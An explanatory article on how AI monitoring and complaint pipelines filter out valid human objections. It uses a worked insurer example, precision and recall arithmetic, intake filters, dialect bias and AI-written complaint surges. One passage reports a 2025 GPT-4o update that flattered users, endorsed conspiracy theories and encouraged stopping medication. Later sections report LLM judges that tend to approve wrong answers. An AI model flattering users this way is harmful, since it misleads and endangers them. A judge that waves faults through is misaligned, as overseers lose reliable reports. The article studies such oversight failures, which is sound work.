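# How AI monitoring pipelines come to filter out valid human objections

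## What happens to a human objection in an AI monitoring pipeline

An AI monitoring pipeline is the chain of filters, classifiers, thresholds and human reviewers that determines which reports about an AI system get attention. Companies, hospitals and public authorities run them because deployed systems make mistakes that testing missed, and because more reports come in than staff can read. A report may be a thumbs-down click, a support email, a formal appeal or a bug report from a researcher. Most reports need no action, but a few describe a real fault, sometimes one that nobody in the organisation knew about.

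An objection is a statement by a person that the AI system, or a decision it made, is wrong or harmful. A complaint, in the ordinary sense, is broader. *Complaint*, a lexicon entry from NIST, the US standards institute, covers any spoken or written expression of dissatisfaction with a product or service where the person expects a response "explicitly or implicitly". A complaint about prices fits that definition but is not an objection to an AI system. The word "implicitly" is still useful, because many people who want a decision reviewed never write that they are appealing it.

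### Who objects

Users are the most obvious people to object to an AI system, but others may too. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a public reporting scheme for deployed AI and include patients, health workers, loan applicants and users' relatives among the people who might report. Some of these people never chose to use the system and may not know that it exists.

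Human objections end up in different places. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs et al., 2026) studied a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city judge who is eligible for welfare benefits. Residents can take a grievance to a caseworker or the complaints department, and then to the municipal ombudsman if that does not settle it. Even with those routes, the study lists as a potential hazard that people may be unable to contest a wrongful decision. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) found that even researchers who discover flaws in AI systems often do not know what to report or where.

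Software also produces warnings, and much of the research on filtering concerns those. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, treats such alerts separately from user reviews, incident tickets and bug reports. A machine alert typically fires because a measured quantity crossed a limit that an engineer set beforehand. It has a fixed format and indicates a known kind of problem. An objection comes from a person, who may word it badly. Most of its value is that it may concern a fault nobody has defined yet. myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.3*, a copy of guidance from NIST's framework for managing AI risk, explains that such reports are collected because the people who build and run a system may be unable to see many of its effects.

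Some human objections are wrong. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) describes an AI system for training emergency call-takers, with 114 trainees and 1,120 completed sessions. Of the errors that trainees reported, 28.24% were the trainees' own mistakes. Quality assurance staff therefore check each claim against operating standards before developers act on it. Trainees under stress are not typical of people who complain about AI, so the percentage is weak evidence about other settings, but any pipeline needs a similar check.

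### One complaint from arrival to closure

Suppose a large travel insurer lets an AI system decide small medical claims, and customers have 30 days after treatment to file. One customer sees a doctor in Chicago on 3 April and files on 20 April, 17 days later. The clinic dates the receipt 04/03, in the American format. The system reads this as 4 March, counts 47 days and refuses the claim. The customer writes back, "your robot says late. I was NOT late, ask the clinic".

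The customer is right, and the same fault can affect any American receipt from the first twelve days of a month. But the customer doesn't mention date formats in the message, because they don't know one is involved.

The message arrives through a form. The State of Oregon's *User Feedback* (2026), a policy for AI systems that state agencies build or configure, sets a reasonable minimum for such a form: thumbs up or down and, after a thumbs down, a category (wrong, incomplete, unsafe, unclear, other), with optional free text, attachments and an email address. The customer ticks "wrong" and attaches nothing. Some pipelines also look for dissatisfaction that users haven't reported. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system at Amazon in which a language model reads an AI agent's logs and picks out explicit signals, such as a thumbs down, and implicit ones, such as a user who corrects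 the agent or rephrases a request.

Next, a classifier labels the message "disputes deadline", a category the insurer's staff know well, because it mentions lateness. The pipeline then groups it with very similar messages from thousands of customers who really did file late. The order of these steps differs between systems and affects the result. AR-Miner, an early tool for sorting app reviews that *Triage in Software Engineering* describes, first filters out apparent noise, then clusters the remaining reviews by topic, ranks them by how informative they are and displays the top of the list, so a review removed in the first step cannot add to the size of a cluster later.

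Every report also has a score. If the score is above a set threshold, the report becomes an alert, which the pipeline puts before a human reviewer. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and the customer's message scores 0.31. The pipeline mutes the message, meaning that it keeps it from reaching a reviewer. A pipeline can mute a report by deleting it, ranking it low, grouping it with others or closing it automatically. Here it closes the report automatically and sends a standard letter that explains the 30-day rule.

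If the message had reached a reviewer, they would have opened the claim, looked at the receipt and probably seen the problem within a minute, unless a long run of groundless alerts had already dulled their attention. A pipeline can use more than a score to decide what reaches a reviewer. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) describes a pipeline where an automatic judge sorts an agent's answers but does not make the final decision. Answers go to human review if they are high-risk, low-scoring or clearly different between languages, if the automatic judgment is uncertain, or if a person has marked them.

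That system closes a failure case only when the fault has stopped recurring across several consecutive rounds of testing and the repair has caused no new failures of the same origin. The insurer's pipeline, by contrast, closes the customer's case when the letter goes out and records it as "resolved, no action needed". If the insurer later retrains its filter on past outcomes, that record becomes an example of a message that deserved no attention.

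### Counting the errors

A valid objection is one that a competent reviewer with the full facts would uphold. The filter never has the full facts, only an eleven-word message and a ticked box, so an objection has to need less evidence to get a review than to win. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes a triggering standard, which requires enough evidence to show a serious possibility of error, from an overturn standard, which requires enough to reverse the decision. A filter that applies the overturn standard to a short message will mute the customer for failing to prove something only the claim file can show.

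Now let the insurer receive 100,000 reports a month, of which 200 are valid. The share of all incoming reports that are valid is the base rate, here 0.2%. Any filter sorts these reports into four piles. For an invented but plausible filter that raises 2,000 alerts a month, they might look like this:

| | Becomes an alert | Muted |
|---|---|---|
| Valid (200) | 150 caught | 50 missed |
| Not valid (99,800) | 1,850 false alarms | 97,950 rightly muted |

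Precision, the share of alerts that are valid, is 150 out of 2,000, or 7.5%. Recall, the share of valid objections that become alerts, is 150 out of 200, or 75%. Accuracy, the share of all reports that the filter sorts correctly, is nearly useless here because a filter that muted every report would be 99.8% accurate, compared with 98.1% for this one.

Even a well-built filter can have low precision when valid objections are rare. A far more accurate filter, one that correctly sorts 99% of valid reports and 99% of the rest, would catch 198 valid objections but also raise 998 false alarms, because invalid reports far outnumber valid ones. Five out of six alerts would be false. Security teams have dealt with this problem for decades and know it as the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues,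 2026) cites measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

The insurer's 0.2% is an assumption, as is the figure of any organisation that has never checked its own. The base rate of valid objections to AI could be much higher, and it surely differs between systems. *Triage in Software Engineering* gives an older estimate that about 30% of app reviews are useful to developers, though a useful review is not the same as a valid objection.

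### Why organisations filter at all

Reading all 100,000 reports at five minutes each would take the insurer more than 8,300 hours a month, the work of over fifty full-time reviewers. Reading only the 2,000 alerts takes about 167 hours, slightly more than one reviewer's workload. Those alerts include 150 valid reports, though the filter wrongly mutes another 50 people. If the same reviewer read 2,000 reports picked at random instead, they would find about four valid reports and miss about 196.

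People's objections also go unheard when nobody reads the queue, no matter how serious the objections are. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) similarly argues that without an order of priority, analysts monitoring AI agents spend as much effort on a minor anomaly as on a critical failure, so the critical failure has to wait.

The queues are also growing, partly because AI now helps people to complain. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the Guardian, an association of British local government lawyers says that most complaints are now ten times as long as before, and the longest known one ran to about 200 pages. Staff still have to work out whether each complaint contains a genuine grievance. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 surges in demand on public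 services across 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI use. They acknowledge that their method cannot show that AI caused the surges, but officials made the attribution in most cases.

Governments' alternatives to filtering are often worse for people with valid objections. They can charge fees, require in-person appointments or close the digital channel. Schmitz and colleagues note that these obstacles work quickly but disproportionately deter poorer and less digitally literate people. A few authorities have dismissed consultation responses in batches, and a filter that at least scores each report separately seems fairly humane by comparison.

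### The error that leaves no record

The insurer can identify only one of the two kinds of mistake in the table from its records. A reviewer opens each of the 1,850 false alarms and marks it as a false alarm, so the insurer can count them and work out what the review hours cost. The 50 missed objections are marked "resolved", as are the 97,950 reports that the filter muted correctly, so somebody would have to read muted reports to find the 50.

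Even careful researchers check little of what their filters reject. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts for accounts of harm from AI, and kept 575,000. They set the filter to favour recall so that they would not lose people who describe a harm in unusual words. To check the filter, they read 50 kept posts and 50 rejected ones, and reported a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. Those figures imply that 35 of the 50 kept posts were correct and one of the 50 rejected posts was a miss. This recall figure treats the two groups as equal in size, but the filter rejected about nine times as many posts as it kept. If one in fifty of the roughly 5.1 million rejected posts was a miss, the filter missed around 100,000, and its recall over all the posts was nearer 0.80. That estimate rests on a single missed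 post, so the true figure could be well above or below it.

Some muted objections resurface because the customer writes again, goes to an ombudsman or tells a newspaper. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained publicly that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues observe that this fault was unusually well suited to social media because it appeared to affect everybody and made for funny or alarming screenshots. A fault that makes a system misread some American receipts is less likely to get attention there, since it affects fewer people and the screenshots would be dull.

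Security teams deal with the imbalance by treating the two errors as unequal. Ndichu and colleagues explain that suppressing an alert about a real attack can lead to unlimited damage, while a false alert takes up only an analyst's time, so production filters typically aim to suppress less than 2% of real attacks. For the insurer, that would mean muting at most four valid objections a month. The comparison is limited, however, because a missed attack hurts the organisation that missed it, whereas a missed objection mostly hurts the person who made it and even saves the insurer the cost of the claim. There is therefore less reason to expect the insurer to correct itself.

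Suppose the insurer's managers ask for fewer false alarms, so the team raises the threshold. Alerts fall from 2,000 to 1,000, of which 120 are valid. Precision rises from 7.5% to 12% and false alarms drop from 1,850 to 880. Both changes look like improvements on the chart, but the number of valid objections missed rises from 50 to 80.

Raising a filter's threshold can reduce the false alarms that an organisation can count, but it can also mute more valid objections without the organisation knowing. If the scores don't change, a higher threshold can only remove alerts, so recall either stays the same or falls. How far it falls depends on where the valid objections sit among the scores. Other kinds of tuning can raise or lower the number of missed objections. For example, a better classifier, or a form that asks for the receipt, could reduce both false alarms and missed objections. On a chart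 of false alarms, that improvement would look the same as the change that muted 30 more people.

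## Deciding which complaints to reject on arrival

Many pipelines run intake filters before any classifier estimates whether a complaint is valid. These filters accept or reject a message based on who sent it, how often they send messages, the words they used and which boxes they filled in. The filters use few resources, and most of what they remove is worthless. But a rejected message never gets a validity score, so it is also missing from the figures for every later step.

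The travel insurer's scoring filter catches 150 of 200 valid objections a month. If the insurer adds intake filters that reject 20 of the 200, the scoring filter will catch three quarters of the remaining 180, which is 135. The team that runs the scoring filter will still measure 75% recall because it counts only the reports that reach the filter, but recall across all 200 valid objections will have fallen to 67.5%.

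### What each filter catches and loses

Spam filters look for adverts, malicious links, automated accounts and text that many senders share. Relying on shared text is risky because people with the same problem often copy the same template, and a chatbot may now write them similar letters. Mondaq describes this problem at the US credit bureaus, which keep records of people's borrowing for lenders. Their software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, which blocks mass mailings but can also block letters that separate consumers drafted with ChatGPT.

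Duplicate removal compares each message with earlier ones. An exact copy sent from the same account a minute later is nearly always a double click, and nobody loses anything if the pipeline drops it. Dropping near copies is riskier. If the insurer's customer sends the same text again with a letter from the clinic that states the date, a text comparison finds almost no difference between the two messages, although the second one proves the case. Two customers who both write "I was not late" also have separate claims, so neither message is a duplicate.

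Limits per sender stop one person or program from filling the queue, but they work badly when many people look like one sender to the software. Schmitz and colleagues report that Japanese authorities responded to a surge in one public consultation by blocking submissions by internet address, and everyone in a hospital or library may share a single address. A frequent sender can also have the best evidence. The Chicago clinic might complain about thirty refused patients in a week. Its thirty American receipts would reveal the date fault much faster than one customer's message could, but a cap of five would discard most of them.

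Required fields keep out messages that staff cannot act on, but also complaints from a relative who has no policy number or a person whose problem fits none of the categories. Losing complaints that fit no category matters more for AI systems, since a new kind of fault won't have a category yet. An "other" box with free text solves much of this, as long as the pipeline doesn't rank "other" last.

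Some complaint forms include fields for facts that only the organisation can confirm. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that forwards complaints to financial companies, now requires people complaining about a credit report to attest that they first disputed the error with the credit bureau. According to Native Finance's *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes*, the agency stops processing a complaint if the bureau reports no earlier dispute. The law firm Cooley thinks the requirement applies only to credit-report complaints, while NCLC (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that the accompanying notices apply more broadly.

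If a complaint is accepted only when the customer has already disputed the problem with the company, the number rejected depends heavily on whose records count. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that about 90% of consumers reported an earlier dispute. Experian confirmed earlier disputes at about the same rate, but Equifax confirmed only about 37% and TransUnion about 30%. If the companies' answers had decided which complaints were accepted, this condition would have stopped few complaints about Experian and more than half of those about Equifax. The gap is probably due to differences in record-keeping, since the customers are unlikely to differ that much. An insurer that tells customers to "try the chatbot first" and then checks the chatbot's logs would have the same problem whenever the chatbot failed to recognise a dispute.

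The credit bureaus also provide the closest thing to a measured loss from an intake rule. In 2021 the three largest bureaus left most complaints in one class unreviewed because they suspected, without substantiating it, that a third party was involved. Reported relief, usually a correction to the credit report, fell from nearly 25% of complaints to under 2%, according to the CFPB (2023). Worse complaints could explain some of that fall but probably not most of it, because a bureau that doesn't review a complaint has little chance to find its own mistake. The case applies fairly well to AI, since these people were also disputing automated records about themselves.

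### Anger, dialect and second languages

An abuse filter typically gives each message a toxicity score and blocks those above a threshold. This protects staff from threats and slurs, but people with a real grievance are often angry, and people who report an offensive chatbot have to quote it. If an AI system calls a customer a slur and the customer copies the slur into the complaint, the filter may block the complaint as abuse.

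Researchers have measured such errors for African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. *How AI Fails* (2025), which presents a teaching tool on bias in toxicity models, compares scores for posts in this dialect and in standard American English. Most of the standard posts scored very close to 0, while the median for African American English was around 0.05, a gap too small to block anybody at an ordinary threshold. But the false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that the model wrongly flags as toxic, was higher for African American English at every threshold except the extremes. Raising the threshold will therefore block fewer harmless messages overall, but will still block a larger share of those in the dialect than of those in standard American English.

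*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to two times more likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. Part of the error came from the people who labelled the training data. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its probable dialect.

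The same review describes a 2018 finding that words for identity groups can become false signals of toxicity if they appear too often in abusive training examples. Complaints about discrimination are at particular risk of being rejected, because they usually have to name the group, as in "your system refuses Muslim applicants".

All this evidence comes from social media rather than complaints, and the models in the older studies are several generations behind current ones. The direction of the error probably carries over, but the factor of two may not. The studies also measure dialect rather than tone, so they don't show how often a filter blocks someone just for being furious. Second-language speakers may face a similar problem if their blunt phrasing resembles rudeness. For example, "Your robot says late" could come from an angry native speaker or a calm person with little English.

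The insurer can protect its staff without discarding the complaint. It can blur the offensive words or have a language model restate the complaint neutrally, then pass it on with a warning and the original attached. A toxicity score is useful for deciding how to show a complaint to a reviewer, but it contains almost no information about whether the complaint is right.

### The surge in complaints written with AI

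Organisations are under pressure to tighten all these filters because AI has made complaints easier to write. In October 2026 the UK's information regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance titled *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, which reports that staff at public bodies find AI-written FOI requests long, repetitive and hard to interpret. The guidance adds that AI "may explain" why many authorities received more requests in 2025. The ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence*, published that November, describes similar problems with requests for personal data, but also notes that AI gives people the confidence to make them.

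Those documents concern information requests, but complaint teams describe much the same thing. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that Rhondda Cynon Taf Council in Wales noticed more complaints about its social services that were probably written with AI. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reports that British caseworkers face growing workloads without extra budget. Firm numbers are scarcer. The Property Ombudsman, which handles disputes with estate and letting agents, received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI as one cause alongside housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of AI alone.

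The CFPB has much better counts. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Complaints received |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Complaints to the CFPB quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, and 88% of the 2025 complaints were about credit reporting. The agency blames AI tools that help "bad actors" send duplicate and spurious complaints. Complaints had already almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, though AI may well have contributed to the later rise. In a later statement, the CFPB also names credit repair companies, which charge people to dispute entries on their reports, and social media influencers who encourage followers to complain.

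Some of the extra complaints also had merit. The three big credit bureaus closed 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. The companies report this relief themselves, and the CFPB found that they had been using different definitions of it, so these figures are not a count of valid complaints. Still, the bureaus would probably not have reported so many more corrections if the surge had consisted only of junk.

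The increase in relief also varied widely between companies. ProPublica (2026) found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 and under 1% in 2025. Equifax, which had just agreed to outside oversight, showed no similar decline. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB in 2025 as suspected fraud, and a single bureau accounted for more than 90% of them. Either that bureau receives far more fraudulent complaints than the others or it suspects fraud much more readily. The low rate at which a company upholds complaints therefore doesn't show that the complaints are bad.

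Most of the surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected involved ordinary people acting in good faith. Submissions had become more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. This affects the choice of filter, because limiting the number of submissions per sender doesn't prevent forty-page letters.

AI can also make a good complaint look bad. *Using AI to write complaint letters?* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes travellers whose chatbots write letters that read like aggressive legal briefs, with inflated demands and sometimes laws that don't exist. Companies often ignore these letters. Some of the travellers had no case, but a chatbot can write the same letter for a traveller who does. If the insurer's customer had asked a chatbot for help, the message might have been three pages on consumer fraud with one sentence about the clinic's receipt.

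### What five times the volume does to precision

If the insurer's volume rises fivefold, to 500,000 reports a month, the outcome depends on whether the extra reports include valid ones. This example ignores the intake filters and assumes that the scoring filter still has 75% recall and false alarms on about 1.85% of invalid reports.

| | Valid objections | Alerts | Valid alerts | Precision | Valid but muted |
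|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 200 | 2,000 | 150 | 7.5% | 50 |
| Five times the reports, same number valid | 200 | 9,415 | 150 | 1.6% | 50 |
| Five times the reports, five times as many valid | 1,000 | 10,000 | 750 | 7.5% | 250 |

If the number of valid objections stays at 200, precision falls by almost four fifths, even though the filter is no worse than before. If valid objections rise in proportion to the total number of complaints, precision stays the same. In both cases, the insurer needs about five times as many review hours.

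Suppose the insurer still pays for only 2,000 reviews a month and picks them at random from the alerts. With 200 valid objections, the reviewer finds about 32 of them, and the managers see precision collapse. With 1,000 valid objections, the reviewer finds 150, so the managers see the same number of reviews, the same number of valid objections and the same 7.5% precision as in a month before the surge. But the number of people whose valid objections get no review has risen from 50 to 850.

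Real surges probably fall between the two cases. The CFPB's total roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025, while the credit bureaus' reported relief rose by about 60%. Assuming that the filter performs as before is also optimistic. A filter trained on short human messages may score long, detailed ones higher, which would push complaints written without AI down the ranking.

### When the law allows a refusal

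Two European provisions let organisations turn some complaints or requests away, and both are narrower than a typical intake filter.

Article 23(2) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, to stop processing complaints for a reasonable period from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. According to the act's recitals, a complaint is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could tell it is unfounded without any substantive analysis. The platform must warn the person first and judge each case individually, considering how many manifestly unfounded complaints the person sent, what proportion of their total these made up, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. It must also publish its policy with examples.

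A filter that counts rejections could easily mistake valid complaints for misuse. Suppose a platform's software automatically dismisses a user's first three complaints and treats the dismissals as proof of misuse. The dismissals don't show that the complaints were manifestly unfounded, and they may have been caused by the very fault the user is complaining about. A simple count also treats a charity with five silly complaints out of 200 the same as a person with five out of six, though the charity has a better record. If the software blocks the sender without warning, it also skips a step that might have fixed the problem by itself.

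Article 12(5) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, covers requests from people exercising their data rights, which include seeing their data, correcting it and contesting certain fully automated decisions. An organisation may refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee for it, if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, in particular because it is repetitive. The organisation must prove that the request meets this standard. If it refuses, it must tell the person within a month why it did so and how to complain to a regulator or go to court. Where the GDPR applies, a message like "your robot says late" could count as such a request. If it did, closing it automatically with a standard letter about the 30-day rule would not be a proper refusal.

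The UK version of this test is strict. The ICO's *When can we consider a SAR to be manifestly unfounded or excessive?* requires strong justification and clear evidence to refuse a request, and tells organisations to treat a request from a representative as if the person had made it. That makes a crude limit per sender hard to justify when the sender is a solicitor or charity with many clients. The ICO also says a request is not invalid because it was written using AI or because it contains false statements or invented case law. The law firm DAC Beachcroft thinks some AI-generated requests could still meet the test for refusal, but suggests speaking to the person first to end the exchange of AI-written emails.

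Borrowing rules from freedom-of-information law to reject complaints is risky. The ICO's list of possible grounds for refusing a request under that law includes a group using AI to send many related requests as part of a campaign. Slaughter and May's *AI generated DSARs* points out that the bar for refusing a personal data request is usually slightly higher. A rule against campaigns could also exclude valid complaints, because a hundred customers with American receipts and the same valid objection would look very much like a campaign if the same chatbot had helped them all.

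### Reject, delay, merge, ask or sample

Outright rejection is safe only when a message contains nothing to judge, such as an advert, a virus or an exact duplicate from the same account. The pipeline should still record which rule rejected the message and, if a real person sent it, tell them. Any other message should be handled in a way that does less harm than rejection if the decision is wrong.

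Delaying review keeps complaints in the queue and works well for a sudden spike, but it fails when volume stays high. With 9,415 alerts and 2,000 reviews a month, the insurer's queue would grow by more than 7,000 every month, and a delay of that kind amounts to rejection without acknowledging it. Delay is also a poor choice for urgent complaints, such as a report that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

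Merging works well for repeated complaints. If the pipeline combines the messages but keeps every version of the text, all attachments and a count of the separate people who complained, reviewers can read one case and lose little information. It is harder to decide how similar two complaints must be before they can be merged safely, and the answer depends on how the pipeline groups them.

Asking for more detail can save a vague complaint from rejection, but each extra request makes some people give up, and their complaints may be valid. Length is also a weaker sign of sincerity now that people can have a chatbot write another three pages. Questions with short, checkable answers work better. The insurer could ask "What date did you see the doctor?" and compare the reply with the receipt it already has. If the person doesn't reply, the insurer should not treat the complaint as withdrawn.

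A discard audit, which is a review of a sample of rejected messages, takes little work and is the only one of these options that shows what the filters wrongly reject. Its usefulness depends on which messages are sampled. Suppose the insurer's intake filters reject 10,000 messages a month, including the 20 valid objections. A random sample of 300 would contain 0.6 valid objections on average, and more often than not it would contain none, so the managers might conclude that the filters are working well. If all 20 were among 1,000 messages that the abuse filter blocked, a random sample of 300 from those 1,000 would contain about six.

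## Recognising a valid objection in user feedback

Once a message has passed the intake filters, the pipeline has to label it. With a chatbot or an AI agent, much of the material to label is something the user did or typed mid-conversation, such as a thumbs down, a repeated question or a sudden exit, and was never addressed to the organisation. A label such as "dissatisfied" is a guess about the user's mood, which is only loosely related to whether the user is right. A pipeline that discards weak guesses as noise can therefore remove valid objections before anybody has considered their merits.

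### What users do when an answer is wrong

Few people press the rating buttons, and those who do are an unusual group. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, 372 developers sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 replies, or 0.6%. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines ratings of Anthropic's Claude and warns that the raters selected themselves. About three quarters of those ratings were positive in late 2024, but a high approval score reveals little about the people who never rated anything.

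When ratings are missing, pipelines infer dissatisfaction from users' behaviour. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted six negative signals in about 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant. For every signal except the dislike button, they used fixed rules to find candidates and a language model to check them.

| Signal | What it looks like | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The user sends nearly the same request again | 10,337 |
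| Rephrase | The user asks again in different words | 4,773 |
| Skim | The next message comes too soon for the user to have read the reply | 756 |
| Complain | The message contains a typical phrase of complaint | 199 |
| Dismiss | The message contains a typical phrase of dismissal | 187 |
| Dislike | The user presses the button | 65 |

Repeated requests outnumbered dislikes by about 160 to one, but common signals like these are more ambiguous. Someone may ask for the same thing again because the first version was good.

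Abandonment is even harder to interpret. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied users often leave without comment. But dissatisfied users leave too. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of the conversations ended immediately after the assistant made a poor attempt to fix the problem. In the logs, a wrongly refused customer who closes the chat window looks the same as one who got what they wanted. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes two general problems with such data: taking no action doesn't in itself express a view, and some answers are much more likely than others to prompt any action.

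The pipeline then has to combine these signals into a score. In the Amazon system that Zhao and colleagues describe, explicit signals have a weight of 1.0, fairly reliable implicit signals 0.8, and less reliable implicit signals 0.5. The software multiplies each signal's weight by its confidence that the signal is present, and the highest result becomes the session's score. It escalates any session that scores at least 0.7 or contains an explicit signal. The designers count abrupt abandonment as an explicit signal.

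Under these rules, a signal with a weight of 0.5 can never trigger escalation by itself, because even complete confidence gives a score of only 0.5. Several such signals together can't trigger it either, because the software takes the highest score rather than the sum. A signal with a weight of 0.8 needs a confidence of at least 0.875. Users who press a button are therefore more likely to trigger escalation than users who politely try three times to explain what went wrong.

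### How a model decides what is noise

Many pipelines now leave these decisions to an LLM judge, a large language model that grades answers or sorts reports. Even detecting feedback is difficult for these judges. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had GPT-4o-mini label every user message after the first in 108 real conversations. The model found about 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and about 61% of the messages it labelled as feedback did contain it. Newer models are probably better at this, although two human annotators also disagreed on some messages.

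Hong and colleagues tested 26 newer models on 1,000 interactions that had drawn negative feedback and 1,000 that had drawn positive feedback. All 26 tended to rate interactions as good. The most accurate overall, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1% of the good interactions but only 61.5% of the bad ones, and DeepSeek V3 recognised just 11.6% of the bad ones. When the researchers added a "neutral" option, many models used it for the difficult bad cases. In a complaints pipeline, a "neutral" label would probably mean that nobody reviews the complaint. A model the researchers trained on real feedback caught 72.4% of the bad interactions but misjudged more of the good ones.

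The bias towards approval extends beyond questions of user experience to questions of correctness. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of right and wrong answers, and roughly 60–65% of the errors made by the three best were wrong answers accepted as right. An insurer that uses such a judge to check its own AI's claim decisions should expect more undeserved approvals than undeserved criticisms.

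The evidence a judge has may matter more than its ability. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges that are given only a system's output with judges that are also given the facts the output should match. On one test collection, the best judge without the facts had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where guessing gives 0.5, while the worst judge with the facts reached 0.775. If the insurer has to choose, giving its present model the claim file will probably help more than switching to a better model.

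Some filters deliberately exclude feedback that seems personal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to keep only feedback that should apply to every future user with the same question. It kept 47.9%, and a human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its decisions. The filter suits their purpose of improving answers in general, because a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan hasn't found a fault. The same filter would be dangerous in a complaints pipeline, because an objection like "I was NOT late" appears to concern one customer and one claim. Somebody has to open the file to see the general fault with American dates.

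### The dispute over whether feedback is noise

Liu and colleagues concluded that user feedback is informative about users but noisy as training data. They took chatbot answers that had drawn negative feedback in two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat, and had GPT-4o-mini write one set of replacements from the user's original request alone and another from the request, the first answer and the user's objection. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 replacements at a time, and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

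| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without → with feedback | WildBench, without → with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.65 → 24.47 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 48.97 → 41.47 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 27.97 → 23.38 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.66 → 31.80 |

Using the feedback raised three of the four scores on the easier benchmark and lowered all four on the harder one, WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely.

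Liu and colleagues also found that users in the LMSYS collection often praised a chatbot for complying with harmful requests, so a developer who rewarded praised answers would reward some of the worst ones. They attribute most negative feedback, by contrast, to answers that really were unsatisfying. Refusals do not explain most complaints, since they made up less than 3% of answers and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. Their "noise" therefore concerns what happens when a developer trains a model on feedback, and is not evidence that users are usually wrong.

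Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the graders are partly to blame for feedback's bad reputation. They tested whether a model could repair a faulty answer better with a user's feedback than without it. Nobody knows for certain what is wrong with an answer in a real conversation, so they also built a test with known errors. They took answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model make four faulty versions of each, with a different kind of error in each version, for a total of 2,000. One kind of error was a missing essential detail. For example, an instruction to delete inactive users from a database became an instruction to delete all users. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve each answer with and without feedback, and did the same for 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations.

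An automatic judge that saw the feedback decided whether each revision dealt with the issue. The researchers then picked the cases where only the revision made with feedback succeeded. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions in those cases without seeing the feedback, and should have preferred the successful one every time.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors fixed, without → with feedback | 86.3% → 95.6% | 42.7% → 77.9% |
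| Real issues fixed, without → with feedback | 70% → 89% | 26% → 53% |
| Judge preferred the only successful revision, planted errors | 54.6% | 80.9% |
| Judge preferred the only successful revision, real issues | 34% | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, so the 34% figure means that it chose the faulty revision in at most 66% of cases. A tie is also wrong here, because only one of the two revisions dealt with the issue. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that feedback led to more corrections of substance, while the judge tended to prefer improvements in style.

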